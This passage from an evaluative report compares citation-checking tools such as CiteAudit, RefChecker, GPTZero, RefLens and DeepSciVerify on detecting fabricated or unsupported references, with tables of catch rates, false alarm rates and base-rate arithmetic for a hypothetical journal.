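RefChecker and CheckIfExist missed very few faults but flagged about half of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the faults. The researchers attribute many of the errors to badly extracted references, formatting and gaps in the databases, the same problems that affect Veracity.

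The test is too small to rank the tools precisely. Its references came from only three documents, and one contained 26 of the 33 faults. David Jurgens designed HalRef for papers in ACL's format, so it was also at a disadvantage if the documents used another. Counting only RefChecker's hallucination ratings might improve its result, but Badalova and Mayr don't specify which of its warnings they counted.

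The precision figures are also much higher than a journal should expect, because almost a third of the test references were faulty, a far larger share than in most real manuscripts.

### What a small false alarm rate means for a journal

Yuan and colleagues ran a much larger test, in two parts. For the first, they altered real references to create 2,500 fakes and mixed them with 3,586 genuine ones. The second used 467 faulty and 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts. They counted a reference as fake even if only its year or journal was wrong, so "fake" is broader here than "invalid".

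| System | Created fakes caught | Genuine references flagged beside them | Real-world fakes caught | Genuine references flagged beside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 3.8%, most of CiteAudit's flags would be wrong at a journal where few references are fake. Suppose a journal receives 800 manuscripts a year with 50 references each, and 200 of those 40,000 references are fake. CiteAudit would catch about 194 of the fakes, but it would also flag about 1,510 of the 39,800 genuine references, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

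The other results in the same journal would be:

| Test result used | Fakes caught (of 200) | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, created fakes | 194 | 1,510 | 11% |
| CiteAudit, real manuscripts | 190 | 2,050 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2, created fakes | 183 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, real manuscripts | 157 | 19,000 | 0.8% |
| GPTZero, real manuscripts | 145 | 18,700 | 0.8% |

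GPT-5.2 appears perfect in one test and useless in the other. Even a tool that makes no mistakes on 3,586 references could have a true false alarm rate of almost 0.1%, or about 30 false alarms in this journal. The test on real manuscripts is the better guide because their references include the abbreviations and missing details that editors see every day, whereas the genuine references in the other test came from tidy official records.

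But untidy references can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged far fewer genuine references in the real manuscripts than in the tidy set. Yuan and colleagues also found that general-purpose models didn't reliably search when told to, and that it was unclear where the models' evidence came from. The researchers describe the two sets of results as strongly consistent, which is true of Gemini but not of GPT-5.2 or Claude.

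CiteAudit's results have changed as well. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reported figures from the paper's first version, in which the tool caught all 2,500 created fakes and flagged 167 genuine references, or 4.7%. At that rate, the journal above would get about 1,850 false alarms, and one flag in ten would be correct. The first version ran on a model the researchers hosted themselves, while the revised one uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the final comparison. A publisher with confidential manuscripts should therefore check which version it is using.

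Results for newer models are less complete. Khajavi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, but their scores can't be converted directly into a false alarm rate. Companies have since released stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which might do better on both kinds of reference.

A checker with many false alarms can still save a journal a lot of work. At two minutes each, CiteAudit's 1,704 flags would take about 57 hours to check, compared with more than 1,300 hours for all 40,000 references. Staff time is the main expense, as the software may cost very little. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents per paper in one large scan, which would come to $32 for 800 manuscripts.

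The share of correct flags also rises if fake references are more common. If 2% of the references were fake instead of 0.5%, about one flag in three would be right. Even at 0.5%, more than half would be right if a second check cleared nine out of ten false alarms and wrongly cleared only one fake in 20. The journal's staff would then have about 335 flags to check.

### An audit that flagged 939 sound references

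False alarms have led to a wrong conclusion in at least one published study. In the first version of a preprint, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be resolved, and took this as a sign of widespread hallucination. İlter rechecked the references for the revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), and found that none of the 939 suspicious ones was fabricated.

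The software had caused most of the problem. When it looked for DOIs in the PDFs, it sometimes included the text that followed them, so valid DOIs failed. It also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the second audit, İlter read the references from the papers' LaTeX files and did not count a failed search as proof that a work doesn't exist. This audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check (0.14%). The first audit had therefore missed every fabricated reference and flagged 939 references that were not fabricated. A publisher that receives manuscripts as LaTeX or Word files should probably check those files instead of the PDFs.

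The 13 cases also show the limits of better software. Nine combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. An automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, and İlter had to judge the unresolved cases by hand.

Other audits suggest that most unmatched references are sound. In *Testing Our Foundations*, most of the suspicious references in computing education papers turned out to be valid variants or ordinary errors, though 30 were hallucinated. Janse van Rensburg (2025) used an AI agent to check 2,581 references in 30 documents, and it verified an average of 91.7% of those in published PLOS papers. At that rate, about five references in a list of 60 would remain unverified, which wouldn't mean they were all false.

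### Testing whether a source supports the claim

All of these tools can accept a reference to a real paper that contradicts the sentence citing it. RefLens, a research system from Chung-Ang University in South Korea, tries to detect this. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *RefLens* that it extracts each citing sentence from the manuscript and downloads the cited works from sources the user may access. It then gives an LLM the sentence and the full text of a cited work, and asks for the exact passages that support or contradict the sentence.

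The user sees those passages beside the sentence, with an assessment of whether the citation is valid. Asking for exact quotations is sensible because a person can search the source for them. An LLM's summary would be much harder to check, since it might contain a claim that isn't in the source.

RefLens has no published accuracy figures, and Lee and colleagues leave accuracy tests to future work. They showed a demonstration to 35 students and researchers, who rated the system 4.15 out of 5 for information quality and trust. The participants liked the system, but they could have trusted wrong answers too.

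Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*. Their system first shows an LLM the claim and the cited paper's abstract. If the abstract doesn't settle the question, the system looks for the full text, selects the two passages most similar to the claim and gives them to another LLM. The possible answers are that the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't provide enough information.

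The work exposed several reasons why this is harder than testing whether a paper exists:

- **Access.** The system found abstracts for 94.9% of 412 cited papers but full texts for only 80.8%. A database record is enough to show that a paper exists, but it may not contain the evidence for a claim.
- **Missing detail.** Abstracts often leave out the numbers, conditions and limitations on which a claim depends.
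- **Judgement.** Using abstracts alone, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the source supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake and accepted 34% of the claims for which the evidence was insufficient.
- **Relevant but inconclusive passages.** When an LLM chose the passages from the full text, the system more often accepted claims that the source didn't settle.

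The complete system gave the right answer for about 87% of 91 test claims, compared with 82% for GPT-4 using only abstracts. The difference is about four claims, so a second test could easily produce a different ranking. The contradictory examples were also artificial, because an LLM made them by reversing real sentences. Authors who misuse a source usually do so more subtly, for example by leaving out a condition or turning a correlation into a cause.

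Checking that a reference exists should come first, since nobody can compare a claim with a paper that doesn't exist. FirstPrinciples, which developed CiteCheck and DeepSciVerify, describes a combined process called CiteVerify that removes unverifiable references before it looks for evidence. A journal would need to keep a list of the removed references, because those are the ones an editor most needs to see.

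### Comparing Veracity with the other tools

None of the comparisons by Badalova and Mayr, Yuan and colleagues or Khajavi and colleagues includes Veracity, so its accuracy can't be ranked against its rivals'. *Nature*'s reporters confirmed invalid references in 65 of the 100 publications that Veracity rated as most suspicious, but this figure counts publications, so it can't be compared with results from tests on individual references. Veracity could easily be tested on the 104 references that Badalova and Mayr have published. A larger set that Grounded AI had not seen would be fairer, because a developer can adjust a tool to do well on public test data.

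GPTZero's results also vary too much to give it a single rank. The company claims to catch 99% of flawed references, while Yuan and colleagues, who were promoting their own checker, measured 72%. Conferences may also use GPTZero with different settings.

The tools differ more clearly in what they search and what they check:

| Tool | Sources searched | Faults covered | Place in the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
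| Veracity | Scholarly databases and the web | Non-existent works, wrong details, retractions, irrelevant works, possible lack of support | Writing, submission and editorial assessment |
| GPTZero | The web, Google Scholar, PubMed, arXiv and Crossref | Non-existent works and wrong details | Conference peer review |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | Non-existent works and wrong details | Writing or peer review |
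| CiteCheck | arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and the web | Non-existent works and wrong details | Checking AI-written reports |
| RefChecker | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref and the web | Non-existent works, wrong details and dead links | Single papers or whole conferences |
| HalluCiteChecker | Stored copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP | Titles with no match | Writing or confidential peer review |
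| CiteAudit | The web, Google Scholar and publishers' pages | Non-existent works and wrong details | Writing or peer review |
| RefLens | The full text of cited works | Lack of support for a claim | Reading or peer review |
| DeepSciVerify | Abstracts, then full texts | Lack of support for a claim | Checking AI-written reports |

The accuracy figures below come from different tests, so they are directly comparable only within two groups: CheckIfExist, RefChecker and HalluCiteChecker in one, and GPTZero and CiteAudit in the other.

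| Tool | Published accuracy | Openness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracity | 65 of the 100 highest-risk publications confirmed; recall unknown | Closed | No public price |
| GPTZero | Caught 72% of fakes; flagged 17% and 47% of genuine references in two tests | Closed | Subscription |
| CheckIfExist | Caught 31 of 33 faults; flagged 34 of 71 sound references | Open source | Free |
| CiteCheck | Labelled 88.9% of 792 references correctly | Published design | No public price |
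| RefChecker | Caught 32 of 33 faults; flagged 36 of 71 sound references | Open source | Free, plus LLM fees of about four cents per paper in one scan |
| HalluCiteChecker | Caught 18 of 33 faults; flagged 20 of 71 sound references | Open source | Free |
| CiteAudit | Caught 97% and 95% of fakes; flagged 3.8% and 5.2% of genuine references in two tests | Public web application and test data | Free for up to 500 references a day |
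| RefLens | None | Public code | No public price |
| DeepSciVerify | Judged about 87% of 91 claims correctly | Code on request | No public price |
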